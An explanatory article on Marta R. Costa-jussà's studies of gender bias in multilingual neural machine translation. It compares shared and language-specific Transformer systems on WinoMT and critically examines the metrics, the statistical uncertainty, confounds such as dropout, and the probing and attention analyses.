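# Marta R. Costa-jussà on gender bias in multilingual machine translation architectures

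## How translation systems get gender wrong, and how occupation tests measure it

Gender bias in machine translation is the tendency of translation software to give people the wrong grammatical gender, usually by defaulting to the masculine or to a stereotype about their job. An example is the sentence "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The English noun "developer" has no gender, but a translator into German, Spanish or French has to choose a masculine or feminine form, such as *der Entwickler* or *die Entwicklerin* in German and *el desarrollador* or *la desarrolladora* in Spanish. A human translator works out that "she" is the developer and uses the feminine, but translation systems often use the masculine.

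Marta R. Costa-jussà earned her doctorate at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona in 2008. She was a researcher there, working mainly on machine translation, when she gave the seminar *Gender Bias and Natural Language Processing* (2020). By August 2024, when she helped chair *The 5th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2024), she worked at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. In 2019 she published a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on studies of gender bias in language software. Her later papers cite it for the view that the bias comes mainly from the training text, which mentions more men than women and in which most doctors are male.

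Those later papers also qualify the view. In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2020) reported that two systems with different internal designs differ in how often they get gender wrong, even when trained on the same text. They presented a revised version, *Interpreting Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, at the AAAI conference in 2022.

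### Encoder, decoder and attention

Most neural translation systems of this period are Transformers, a network design from 2017. A Transformer for translation has two halves. One half, the encoder, splits the source sentence into words and fragments of words and turns each into a vector (a list of numbers, 512 of them in Costa-jussà's models). It then passes the vectors through several layers, each of which mixes some information from the other words into every vector. The final vector for a word is its source embedding. It depends on the whole sentence, so the source embedding of "developer" can differ depending on whether a later pronoun is "she" or "he".

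The decoder generates the translation one word at a time. At each step, the attention mechanism gives every source word a weight, and the decoder predicts the next word from the words it has already produced and the weighted sum of the source vectors.

This order makes gender harder to translate. A Spanish translation of the example starts with *El* or *La*, so the decoder's first word already shows the developer's gender. The decoder can get that gender from "she" only if the encoder has already included it in the source embeddings of "the" and "developer", or if attention puts enough weight on "she" itself. Otherwise, the decoder can only rely on the gender developers usually had in the training text.

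One gender error can also lead to another later in the same sentence. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, give the example "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty." Their baseline German system translated "the developer" as the masculine *den Entwickler*, then translated the unambiguous "she" as *er* ("he"), which agrees with the masculine noun.

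### One network for all languages, or a pair of modules for each

The oldest arrangement in neural translation is the bilingual system, which uses a separate model for each language pair in each direction. This scales badly. When Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) wrote *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Google supported over 100 languages, so covering every pair would in theory have taken 100², or 10,000, models. They instead used a single encoder and a single decoder for all languages, with a shared vocabulary of, usually, 32,000 word pieces. The only change to the input is a marker before the source sentence that names the target language. The model trains on a mix of sentences from all the language pairs, and all the languages share all its parameters.

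In this shared system, languages with little training text benefit from those with a lot. The model can also translate between pairs for which it had no examples (zero-shot translation), such as Portuguese to Spanish after training on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish. Johnson and colleagues built theirs on an older type of network, and Costa-jussà's group applied the same method to the Transformer.

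Escolano, Costa-jussà and colleagues (2021), in *Multilingual Machine Translation*, went the other way. In their language-specific system each language has its own encoder and its own decoder, and no two languages have a single parameter in common. Training runs round a loop:

1. Pick a source language *i* and a target language *j*.
2. Take a batch of sentence pairs in those two languages.
3. Run the batch through the encoder of *i* and the decoder of *j*, and adjust those two modules only.
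4. Go on to the next pair of languages.

With English, German, Spanish and French, four encoders and four decoders cover twelve translation directions, where separate bilingual systems would need twelve of each. The modules stay compatible because each is paired with several others. The English encoder has to produce vectors that the German, Spanish and French decoders can all use, which pushes the languages toward a common format even though they share no layers.

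Escolano and colleagues use that common format to add new languages. To add Russian using parallel Russian and English text, they pair a new Russian encoder with the existing English decoder and freeze the decoder, so that training changes only the encoder, which has to learn the format the decoder already handles. For the other direction, they freeze the English encoder and train a new Russian decoder. This took a day, compared with a week to retrain the shared system from scratch. It also improved translation between Russian and English by an average of 3.28 points in BLEU, the standard score of word overlap with a reference translation. However, the shared system scored 1.39 points higher in zero-shot translation between Russian and the other three languages.

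The two systems in the later gender comparison may have been trained with different dropout rates, which could affect the results. Dropout is the share of a network's units that training switches off at random to keep the model from relying too heavily on any of them. Escolano and colleagues set it to 0.1 for the shared system and 0.3 for the language-specific one. The two gender papers give 0.3 and mention no difference between the systems. Yet in the experiments without Russian, all six of their BLEU scores for the two designs translating English into German, Spanish and French match Escolano and colleagues' figures to two decimal places. The matching figures are for a shared system with separate word vectors for its encoder and decoder, and a language-specific system in which each language's encoder and decoder use the same word vectors.

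These look very much like the same models. If they are, the systems being compared differ in dropout and in their treatment of word vectors, as well as in how they share parameters. The difference in dropout matters because raising it improved how language models dealt with stereotypes in work by Webster and colleagues, which the 2020 preprint cites.

### From "my friend" to WinoMT

To count gender mistakes, researchers need sentences for which the correct gender is known. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019), in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, made about a thousand of them from one template: "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as", followed by an occupation from US labour statistics. Other versions replace "her" with "him", "Mary" or "John". In Spanish, "friend" must be translated as *amiga* or *amigo*, and the main score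 is how often the system uses the correct one.

They used the test to try out a remedy. A translation model normally learns its word vectors during training, but they supplied ready-made ones, some of which they had first treated to remove gender associations. They reported a gain of 30 percentage points over the baseline, but it comes entirely from the "Mary" sentences. In those, the baseline produced *amiga* 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.5 percent with the treated vectors in the encoder alone and 100 percent with them in both encoder and decoder. When the sentence contained "her", the baseline already produced *amiga* 99.8 percent of the time.

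Using pre-trained word vectors without debiasing in the encoder alone reduced the use of *amiga* after "her" to 2.6 percent, while using the same vectors in both the encoder and decoder gave 100 percent. The training text was the same, so a system's architecture can greatly affect its choice of gender, at least on this template. But with only one figure per configuration, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from chance variation between training runs.

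The template has an obvious weakness, which is that it contains only one person whose gender is in question. A system can pass by copying the gender of any gendered word it finds. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, made the task harder by joining two existing English test sets, Winogender and WinoBias, into one they named WinoMT. In each of its 3,888 sentences there are two people, usually with occupations for names, and a pronoun that refers to one of them. The pronoun is male in 1,826 sentences, female in 1,822 and neutral in 240. (The components in their own table add up to 1,822 male and 1,826 female, so somebody probably swapped the totals. Nothing hangs on it.)

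Based on US labour statistics, 1,584 sentences in the set are labelled as fitting the stereotype of who does the job and 1,584 as contradicting it, while the other 720 have neither label. The developer sentence contradicts the stereotype, but would fit it if "she" were changed to "he".

Scoring needs no reference translations. After the system under test translates the sentences, an alignment program finds the word in each translation that corresponds to "developer", and a grammatical analyser for the target language extracts the gender from its ending or article. The translation counts as correct if that gender matches the pronoun. Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020), in *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, point out that a sentence counts as an error when the analyser finds no gender at all. For the systems in their study, that happened in fewer than 2 percent of gendered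 sentences in Czech, German and Polish and in about 13 percent in Russian, so measured accuracy in Russian is low for every system.

To check the method, Stanovsky and colleagues collected 9,600 judgements from native speakers. The automatic results matched these judgements 87 percent of the time on average, and the speakers agreed with each other 90 percent of the time. Known problems include the French article *l'*, which is the same before masculine and feminine nouns, and words like the Spanish *sastre* (tailor), for which Stanovsky and colleagues find no feminine form.

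They also found that putting "handsome" before the men and "pretty" before the women raised Google Translate's accuracy in Spanish from 53.1 to 63.5 percent. The pronoun already indicated the correct gender, but the stereotyped adjectives partly offset the occupational stereotype. Recent papers still use WinoMT, including *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) and *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026).

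### Reading the four scores

Gender accuracy is the plainest of the WinoMT scores: the share of all 3,888 sentences in which the translated occupation has the gender that the pronoun indicates. Stanovsky and colleagues add two gaps, both of them differences in F1. For masculine forms, precision *P* is the share of the system's masculine outputs that ought to be masculine, recall *R* is the share of male referents that come out masculine, and F1 combines the two:

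$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$$\Delta G = F_1^{\text{masculine}} - F_1^{\text{feminine}}, \qquad \Delta S = F_1^{\text{fits stereotype}} - F_1^{\text{contradicts it}}$$

Zero is best for both. Later papers define ΔS inconsistently. Saunders and Byrne define it as a difference in accuracy, Kocmi and colleagues use F1 in their text but accuracy in their table caption, and Costa-jussà's two papers describe it in words that fit either. ΔS values may therefore not be comparable across papers. Saunders and Byrne introduced a fourth number, M:F, the ratio of masculine to feminine forms in the output, which should be close to one.

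They wanted it because ΔS alone can make a system look fair even if it always writes the masculine. Such a system gets the 1,826 male sentences right and the rest wrong, so its accuracy is 1,826/3,888, or 47 percent. Its masculine precision is 0.47 and its masculine recall is 1, so its masculine F1 is about 0.64. Its feminine F1 is zero, so ΔG is about 64 points, and M:F is infinite. But ΔS is close to zero, because men make up about half of the sentences that fit the stereotype and about half of those that contradict it, so the system scores around 50 percent on each.

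Conversely, a system that ignored the pronoun and always followed the job's stereotype would get the gender right in exactly half of the 3,168 sentences with a stereotype label, with ΔG near zero and M:F near one. Only ΔS, at 100 points, would reveal its reliance on stereotypes.

Real systems come close to the first of these. In the tests by Stanovsky and colleagues, the commercial system SYSTRAN, translating into Arabic, had an accuracy of 47.0 percent, a ΔG of 49.4 and a ΔS of only 5.3. Microsoft's German system had the highest accuracy of the commercial results, 74.1 percent, with a ΔG of 0.0 and a ΔS of 30.2. Kocmi and colleagues also found that accuracy and ΔS rose together across the 2020 systems, with a correlation of 0.58. When a system stops defaulting to the masculine, it first produces feminine forms for occupations stereotyped as female. A weak system's smaller ΔS is therefore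 poor evidence that it is fairer than a stronger one, and an accuracy in the mid-forties may mean that the system doesn't use the pronoun at all. Minimal Pair Accuracy, a later measure, gives credit only when the gender is right in both the "he" and the "she" version of a sentence, so the always-masculine system would score zero.

### Objections to the sentences

All of this assumes that the test sentences are sound. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined four bias benchmarks and listed pitfalls that threaten their validity as measures of stereotyping. WinoMT was not one of the four, but it consists entirely of sentences from two that were, WinoBias and Winogender, according to Blodgett and colleagues' slides. The 2022 paper by Costa-jussà and colleagues summarizes the pitfalls as including unnatural sentences and failures of logic.

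The developer sentence is somewhat ambiguous, since its grammar allows "she" to be either person. A designer can dislike a design too, but readers choose the developer because that makes better sense of the word "because". A system that takes "she" to be the designer and writes a masculine developer has misunderstood the sentence, and WinoMT counts this as a gender error like any other. Such cases can't be very common, since human agreement on the original test sets was roughly 95 percent, but they make it less clear what the score measures.

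Costa-jussà and colleagues accept the criticism. They write in the 2022 paper that it could affect their conclusions slightly, and that they are working on real-world test sets, for which they cite a corpus of Wikipedia biographies and a larger gender-bias dataset by Levy and colleagues. They offer no measurement to support "slightly". The word is probably fair for a comparison of which system does better, since both translate the same odd sentences. It is much less convincing for the size of any gap, which could easily shrink or grow on text that people actually need translated.

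## The controlled comparison of shared and language-specific systems

To isolate the effect of design, Costa-jussà and colleagues trained a shared and a language-specific system on the same text and used both to translate the WinoMT sentences. The training text came from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, in English, German, Spanish and French, with about 2 million sentence pairs for each pair of languages. In a second round, which appears only in the 2020 preprint, they added 1 million English-Russian sentence pairs from a Yandex corpus to see how a more distant language with a different alphabet would affect each design.

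Every system is a six-layer Transformer with eight attention heads and a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, trained for about 200,000 updates. Bilingual systems, one for each direction out of English, serve as baselines. Each was trained only on its own language pair, a sixth of the Europarl text used for the multilingual systems. The BLEU scores come from news articles, so neither BLEU nor WinoMT tests the systems on the kind of parliamentary language they were trained on.

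The table gives the preprint's scores and the M:F ratios that Costa-jussà and colleagues added in the 2022 paper. "+ru" marks the set with Russian. The bilingual figures are the same in both sets because those systems never train on a third language.

| Into | System | BLEU | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS | M:F | BLEU +ru | Accuracy +ru | ΔG +ru | ΔS +ru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | bilingual | 21.61 | 64.10 | 5.70 | 8.30 | 1.84 | 21.61 | 64.10 | 5.70 | 8.30 |
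| German | shared | 21.39 | 53.86 | 23.59 | 8.33 | 3.87 | 22.11 | 51.65 | 28.48 | 6.82 |
| German | language-specific | 22.01 | 56.28 | 17.45 | 7.83 | 2.92 | 22.06 | 65.48 | 8.62 | 8.09 |
| Spanish | bilingual | 25.82 | 46.00 | 22.90 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 25.82 | 46.00 | 22.90 | 2.40 |
| Spanish | shared | 28.08 | 51.67 | 24.77 | 5.49 | 4.09 | 29.78 | 44.78 | 43.35 | 6.82 |
| Spanish | language-specific | 29.53 | 54.19 | 20.73 | 7.64 | 3.66 | 29.97 | 57.90 | 14.60 | 21.47 |
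| French | bilingual | 26.73 | 42.18 | 21.59 | 14.16 | 2.67 | 26.73 | 42.18 | 21.59 | 14.16 |
| French | shared | 28.43 | 45.55 | 24.99 | 0.06 | 3.88 | 29.63 | 43.67 | 36.86 | 2.34 |
| French | language-specific | 29.74 | 45.81 | 28.45 | 5.64 | 4.63 | 29.92 | 49.10 | 21.51 | 11.43 |
| Russian | bilingual | – | – | – | – | – | 22.98 | 35.50 | 36.70 | 4.10 |
| Russian | shared | – | – | – | – | – | 20.30 | 35.44 | 33.00 | 6.32 |
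| Russian | language-specific | – | – | – | – | – | 23.94 | 32.07 | 36.01 | 11.62 |

### Gender accuracy, and the scores that disagree with it

Without Russian, the language-specific system is 2.42 points more accurate than the shared one in German, 2.52 in Spanish and 0.26 in French. These differences amount to just under a hundred of the 3,888 sentences each in German and Spanish, and ten in French. Both French scores are below the 47 percent that a system would get by always writing the masculine, so perhaps neither system makes much use of the pronoun.

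Adding Russian to the training text widens the gaps between the two systems to 13.83 points in German, 13.12 in Spanish and 5.43 in French. The language-specific system improves by 9.20, 3.71 and 3.29 points respectively, while the shared system gets worse by 2.21, 6.89 and 1.88, even though its BLEU scores rise in all three languages.

The shared system is ahead by 3.37 points in Russian, yet the preprint's abstract counts four language pairs in favour of the language-specific system. The text calls the Russian difference slight and notes that all the systems perform close to random in Russian. The second point is fair, but 3.37 points is more than the language-specific system gains in German or Spanish without Russian, gains that the preprint treats as evidence.

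The other gender scores mostly agree with the accuracy scores for German and Spanish. For French without Russian, the language-specific system is 0.26 points more accurate than the shared one, but its ΔG is worse (28.45 against 24.99) and its M:F ratio is higher, with 4.63 masculine forms for every feminine one against 3.88.

The bilingual German system is awkward for any simple account. Its accuracy of 64.10 percent is well above both multilingual systems without Russian, and its M:F of 1.84 is the best in the table, although its BLEU score is lower than the language-specific system's. Only with Russian does the language-specific system edge past it, by 1.38 points. In Spanish and French the bilingual systems are the least accurate of the three without Russian. (The preprint's text says that the bilingual system beats the shared one in two of the three languages, but its own table shows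 this only for German. The 2022 paper has the count right.)

The 2022 paper drops the Russian set without explaining why, and lists more distant language pairs as future work. Dropping the Russian set removed the only language where the result was reversed, but also by far the largest gaps in the authors' favour. The published version shows an advantage of between 0.26 and 2.52 points.

### Why the shared system does better on stereotypes

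The shared system has a smaller stereotype gap (ΔS) in six of the seven comparisons. The largest difference is in Spanish with Russian, where the shared system scores 6.82 and the language-specific system 21.47. Costa-jussà and colleagues attribute this to the shared system's much lower accuracy on both kinds of sentence, which leaves less room for a difference between them. Saunders and Byrne give a similar warning about systems that write mostly masculine forms.

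The explanation fits Spanish with Russian. The shared system's accuracy there is only 44.78 percent and its ΔG is 43.35, so it is approaching the point of using the masculine everywhere.

This reasoning doesn't hold for French without Russian. The two systems are almost equally accurate and the language-specific one is more masculine, so its ΔS should be lower, but it is 5.64, against 0.06 for the shared system. The Russian results also contradict the reasoning, because the language-specific system is less accurate, yet its ΔS is further from zero. In German with Russian, the more accurate system is nearly 14 points ahead in accuracy but its ΔS is only 1.27 higher, so a more accurate system need not have a much larger stereotype gap.

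Even in Spanish, the explanation is a weaker excuse than it first appears. If ΔS is a difference in accuracy, and the sentences with a stereotype label score about as well as the whole set, then with Russian the shared system gets roughly 48 percent of the stereotype-fitting sentences right and 41 percent of the contradicting ones. The language-specific system gets roughly 69 and 47 percent, a gain of about 20 points where the stereotype helps and about 6 where it misleads. It is more accurate but also more stereotyped, and whether that counts as "less bias" depends on which of the two one cares about.

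### Chance in the sentences and chance in training

Some of these gaps could be luck. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* sentences, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{3888}} \approx 0.008,$$

or 0.8 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so it has to reach about 2.2 to pass the usual 95 percent threshold. The German and Spanish gains without Russian just pass, and the French one is nowhere near. This is a rough calculation. Both systems translate the same sentences, which tends to make the difference more precise than this, but the same occupations keep coming back in WinoMT, which makes it less precise.

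That only covers chance in the choice of sentences. Training also involves chance, because a network starts from random numbers and processes its text in random order, so training twice with the same setup gives two different models. Neither gender paper reports a second training run for any system. The German, Spanish and French scores in each set also come, at least nominally, from the same shared model and the same language-specific model. The sample for judging whether design matters is therefore closer to two models of each kind than to 3,888 sentences.

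Work on English language models suggests that this kind of luck can have a large effect. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) retrained Google's language model BERT from different random starting points and tested the results on Winogender, one of the two sources of WinoMT. The score is the correlation between how strongly a model links "she" to an occupation and the real share of women in it. Averaged for each starting point, the scores came to 0.45 ± 0.11, where a spread of only ±0.05 would be expected if the starting point made no difference. Two of the starting points differed by 0.20. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same instructions with three random seeds. Their scores for cognitive biases varied moderately, and somewhat more than their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Both results make it hard to trust a gap of two points between single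 runs, though neither gives a margin of error for a translation system.

In the preprint, adding Russian raised the language-specific system's German accuracy from 56.28 to 65.48, while BLEU barely changed, from 22.01 to 22.06. If the gain is due to chance, chance can shift accuracy by 9 points, and the original 2.42-point advantage means very little. If the Russian text caused it, the effect must have come through the English encoder, the only module used for English-to-German translation that the Russian pairs train directly. In that case, a million sentences containing no German changed German accuracy nearly four times as much as the choice of architecture did. The 13-point gaps with Russian are harder to dismiss because they are larger than this change, but they still rest on one model of each kind.

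The language-specific scores with Russian may not even all come from one model. In a longer journal article from 2022, Escolano and colleagues report the same English-to-Russian BLEU score as the preprint, 23.94, which they got by adding Russian modules to a finished system and freezing the old ones. That procedure cannot change translation between the original languages, yet the preprint's German, Spanish and French scores all changed. Most likely, the Russian row comes from one model and the other three from another.

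### Dropout and word vectors

The gap may also reflect settings unrelated to sharing. The evidence is indirect. The gender papers state a dropout of 0.3 for the shared system, but its BLEU scores match those of Escolano and colleagues, which suggests that dropout was 0.1. The shared system's scores with Russian (22.11, 29.78 and 29.63) also appear in the 2022 journal article, which gives dropout as 0.1 for the shared design and 0.3 for the language-specific one. A mistake in describing the settings, in either set of papers, would explain the conflict as well as a real difference between the models would.

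Dropout could matter here because it stops a network from relying on single cues, such as the link between an occupation and a gender. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this on the large version of BERT by training it further on Wikipedia, with dropout raised from 0.10 to 0.15 for attention weights and 0.20 for hidden activations. The Winogender correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.10. For ALBERT, a related model that normally uses no dropout, a rate of 0.05 lowered the correlation from 0.50 to 0.21.

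The result has limits. Webster and colleagues report the best settings from a search, a measure based on real biographies from the web did not change, and the associations between names and gendered words got slightly stronger in ALBERT. These are also English language models, so the effect on translation could be smaller or even go the other way. Still, the difference between 0.1 and 0.3 is larger than any they tried, and their main finding suggests it would favour the language-specific system. Costa-jussà and colleagues cite this work as evidence that bias doesn't come from data alone, and its advice to "be mindful of seemingly innocuous configuration differences" also applies to their own comparison.

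The second setting is whether the word vectors are tied, meaning that an encoder and a decoder use the same table of vectors instead of separate ones. Judging by the BLEU scores, the comparison without Russian is between an untied shared system and a tied language-specific one.

In tests by Escolano and colleagues, tying raised the language-specific design's English-to-German BLEU from 19.44 to 22.01, but the shared design's only from 21.39 to 21.51. Its effect on gender is unknown. Tying may affect gender too, because in Escudé Font and Costa-jussà's template test, supplying ready-made vectors to one half of the network instead of both nearly eliminated feminine translations.

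With Russian added, both systems appear to use tied word vectors, so dropout would be the only one of these two differences left. That makes the second comparison somewhat cleaner than the first. The shared system's drop in accuracy after Russian was added can't safely be blamed on Russian, since the system's word vectors seem to have changed at the same time.

In their journal article, Escolano and colleagues reprint all twelve BLEU scores of the untied shared system, but label them as coming from a shared system trained only on language pairs that include English. If that label were right, the two systems in the gender comparison would not have been trained on the same text. The label seems more likely to be a mistake, because the scores are higher in eleven of twelve directions than those of a system in the same table that was trained on more language pairs.

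### Separate modules or simply more room

The two designs differ in size even with identical settings. The shared system has to fit all twelve translation directions into about 60.5 million parameters, whereas the language-specific system stores four encoders and four decoders, each for a single language, and so has up to four times as many parameters in total. Escolano and colleagues say that they compare like with like because any single translation uses about 60.5 million parameters in either system, which is true of the computation but not of the total size.

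In the 2022 paper, Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that a model using one set of parameters for every language learns good mappings between languages but discards features particular to each, such as gender. This effect is hard to distinguish from that of having too few parameters. The obvious test, which neither gender paper includes, would be a shared network with four times the parameters. If it performed as well as the language-specific system, the remedy would be a bigger model, and keeping the languages separate would be unnecessary.

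The bilingual systems partly test the role of capacity, because each devotes a whole network to one translation direction. If capacity were all that mattered, they should beat the shared system in every language. They beat it by 10.24 points in German but trail it by 5.67 in Spanish and 3.37 in French. They also learn from much less text, so the comparison is inconclusive. Webster and colleagues found no consistent relation between size and gendered correlations in four versions of BERT, from 29 to 334 million parameters, which is weak evidence against the idea that more capacity reduces bias.

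### The claim that algorithms amplify bias

The impact statement in the 2022 paper goes a step beyond the paper's results. It notes that people tend to attribute bias to data, then states, "Our work shows that algorithms amplify this bias." Christine Basta, a co-author, repeats the point in *Gender bias in natural language processing* (2022), a doctoral thesis supervised by Costa-jussà. Basta writes that the evaluation studies "unveiled that algorithms amplify the bias".

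A system amplifies a bias when its output is more skewed than its training text, but the experiment measures only the output. Among the Spanish systems without Russian, the shared system writes 4.09 masculine forms for each feminine one on WinoMT, where men and women are almost equally common, and the language-specific system writes 3.66. Both systems would have reduced the imbalance if the Spanish half of Europarl used masculine forms for such occupations ten times as often as feminine ones, and increased it if the ratio were two to one. The papers don't count these forms in Europarl, so the scores can't show whether either system amplified the bias. They do show that the training text alone doesn't determine the result, since two systems given the same text made different gender errors.

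## Evidence from inside the models

Costa-jussà and colleagues blame the shared system's gender errors on its tendency to discard language-specific features. Gender is an odd example, because three of the four languages in the main experiment have it. A narrower version of the idea seems more plausible, in which the shared encoder gets proportionally less training in carrying gender from a later pronoun back to an earlier noun. Only the three of its twelve translation directions that start from English require this, whereas an encoder that handles only English has to do it throughout its training. In the other nine directions, the source language is German, Spanish or French, where the noun or its article usually shows a person's gender already. Costa-jussà and colleagues don't make this argument, but their first analysis bears on it because it measures how much gender information reaches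 the English word vectors.

### Reading gender from the source embeddings

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. Costa-jussà and colleagues used a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between groups of points, to predict gender (male, female or neutral) from source embeddings. They trained it on 1,000 randomly chosen WinoMT sentences, tested it on the other 2,888, and ran the experiment ten times. They probed the occupation and the "The" in front of it separately. "The" is more informative because it is the same word in every sentence, so any gender information in its vector has to come from the context.

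The bilingual English-German system came first, about 30 percent ahead of the other bilingual systems. The language-specific system came next and beat the shared system on both words. This ranking broadly matches the systems' gender accuracy on WinoMT, and Costa-jussà and colleagues conclude that systems with more gender information in their embeddings translate gender better.

The match is incomplete, though. Without Russian, the language-specific system is over 10 points more accurate in German than in French, and its English encoder can't account for the difference because it uses the same one for both. The probe also doesn't explain the effect of adding Russian. Changes in probe scores ranged from a 1 percent gain to a 3 percent loss, while translation accuracy changed by up to 9 points.

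It is also unclear what a high score means. The probe gives the right answer if the vector for "The" encodes only that "she" appears somewhere in the sentence, without linking "she" to the developer rather than the designer. Running the same probe on the other person's noun would have helped to distinguish the two cases, but neither paper reports this.

In *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019) applied the same kind of classifier to ELMo, an English language model whose word vectors depend on the sentence. They used words with strong female associations, such as "bridal" and "diet", and strong male ones, such as "hero" and "cigar". After training on 1,000 of these words, the classifier sorted the other 4,000 with an average accuracy of 85.56 percent. Basta and colleagues took this accuracy as a sign of bias, whereas the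 later papers consider it useful that a classifier can detect gender.

Both readings can be right, depending on where the gender comes from. Nothing in a sentence makes a cigar male, so a vector that marks it as male reflects an association in the training text. In WinoMT, the pronoun indicates the person's gender, which is needed to translate the sentence into Spanish. Because WinoMT balances stereotypes, a probe can't score well from them alone. But a vector can hold both the pronoun's gender and the job's stereotype, and this probe would not reveal the stereotype. A probe trained only on the "he" and "she" sentences and applied to the 240 neutral ones could reveal it. If that probe labelled most nurses female, that would be bias in the sense of the 2019 paper.

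### Where the decoder puts its attention

Gender information in the encoder helps only if it reaches the decoder, so the second analysis concerns attention. In symbols, the weighted sum that a decoder layer computes at step *t* is:

$$\text{attn}_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\, f(h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the source embedding of word *i*, $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the attention weight on it, and $f$ is a transformation learned in training. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that comparing the weights to find out which words matter can mislead, because a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing to the sum. In BERT, punctuation gets large weights but contributes little. They proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector instead, $\|\alpha_{t,i} f(h_i)\|$, and both gender papers use that measure.

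In the preprint, Costa-jussà and colleagues summarized these lengths with the coefficient of variation, their standard deviation across the sentence divided by their mean. A high value means that a few words supply most of the sum. They calculated it for the first 100 WinoMT sentences, at the step where the decoder chooses the article that shows the gender, such as *der* or *die*. In the first decoder layer, the shared system's attention was much more concentrated than that of the other systems for every language except Russian. Adding Russian to the training text shifted attention further toward "The", and did so far more in the shared system. They attribute the large changes in gender accuracy to this shift.

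For the 2022 paper, Costa-jussà and colleagues then measured how attention in the fifth decoder layer was divided among "The", the occupation and the rest of the sentence. In their example, a sentence about a female chief, "The chief" should become *la jefa* in Spanish. When the bilingual system generates the article, it draws heavily on "The". According to the probe, the vector for "The" holds little gender information in that system, so it does little to help the decoder select *la* over *el*. The pattern recurred across 100 random sentences. Of the two multilingual systems, the shared one drew more on "The" and the occupation, while the language-specific one drew more on the rest of the sentence, which contains the pronoun.

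Costa-jussà and colleagues conclude that spread-out attention helps. The German results in the preprint conflict with this because the bilingual system is the most accurate of the three without Russian, yet has the most concentrated attention in the second decoder layer. Drawing on the probe, they argue that concentrating on "The" helps the bilingual German system because its vector for "The" contains the gender, but hurts the shared system because its vector contains less gender information.

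That is reasonable, but it also implies that a system with little gender information in "The" should gain from spreading its attention to other words. The bilingual Spanish and French systems spread theirs widely in the second layer, yet without Russian they are the least accurate systems for their languages. Costa-jussà and colleagues attribute these poor scores to the wide attention in the preprint, but in the 2022 paper they attribute the Spanish system's score to concentrated attention in the fifth layer. Both measurements may be correct, since they come from different layers, but if the same 46 percent accuracy can be explained by either too much spread or too little, the explanation doesn't rule much out.

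The later choice of layer is probably the better one. In Kobayashi and colleagues' example from a German-English system, the early decoder layers attend to the source word that matches the decoder's latest input, and the later layers attend to the one that matches its next output. If the same holds here, the preprint's measurements from the first two layers are less relevant to the choice between *el* and *la*.

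Neither measure isolates the pronoun, however. In the developer sentence, "the rest of the sentence" is eleven words, only one of which is "she". (As printed, the formula in the 2022 paper also leaves out the third word of the sentence, presumably by mistake.)

In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Chiara Manna and colleagues at Tilburg University measured how much attention the encoder directs from the occupation to the pronoun in three English-Italian systems. They used only sentence pairs in which the system got both the "he" and the "she" version right. Each layer has several attention units, or heads, working in parallel. In the bilingual system OPUS-MT, a single head in the second layer stood out. In the multilingual systems NLLB-200 and mBART, at least two heads in deeper layers stood out, and these systems also translated gender more accurately.

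Manna and colleagues found several heads in different layers that all attend to the same pronoun. This does not clearly support spread-out attention as Costa-jussà and colleagues use the term, because they mean attention spread over many words. The three Italian systems also differ in size and training data. The Tilburg group found no notable pattern in the attention between decoder and encoder, which is the kind the gender papers analyse.

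They did find that feminine pronouns draw stronger and more localized attention than masculine ones, especially in OPUS-MT and mBART. This could be because the systems default to the masculine and so need the pronoun mainly when the person is a woman. But most of the feminine examples in this analysis involve jobs stereotyped as female, so the pattern may partly reflect the job.

Feminine pronouns also drew more attention in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, where the group tested the language model Llama 2 and two translation models built on it, TowerBase and TowerInstruct. This time they added two sanity checks. The first showed that the three models give almost the same total attention to the prompt, so the differences in prompt format don't distort the comparison. The second showed that attention to the pronoun stayed at 0.04 or below while the models were translating the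 mention of the other person in the sentence, compared with up to 0.19 for the person the pronoun refers to. So these heads distinguish between the two people, which the probe on "The" did not test.

More attention alone did not improve the translations. Attention rose most between Llama 2 and TowerBase, from 0.11 to 0.17 in one head, but gender translation improved only in TowerInstruct, after further training on instructions.

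### The occupations that every system gets wrong

For their third analysis, Costa-jussà and colleagues checked the translations by hand and listed the occupations that the bilingual, shared and language-specific systems all gave the wrong gender in at least 35 percent of sentences. The preprint has 39 such entries across German, Spanish, French and Russian. In 35 of them, the systems translated a woman as a man, even for "hairdresser" in Spanish. The four exceptions are "nurse" in German, "guard" in Spanish, "farmer" in French and "mechanic" in Russian.

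Some of the exceptions have linguistic explanations. The everyday German word for a nurse is the feminine *Krankenschwester*, literally "sick" plus "sister", while the masculine *Krankenpfleger* has a rarely used feminine form. The Spanish *la guardia* is grammatically feminine and generally refers to the police. In the 2022 paper, Costa-jussà and colleagues also discuss "guard" as an error in French and suggest that the common phrase *mise en garde* ("warning") adds feminine uses of *garde* to the training text. The Russian systems may have confused the mechanic with *mekhanika*, the branch of physics. The errors with "guard" and "mechanic" look more like confusion between meanings than stereotypes about who does the job.

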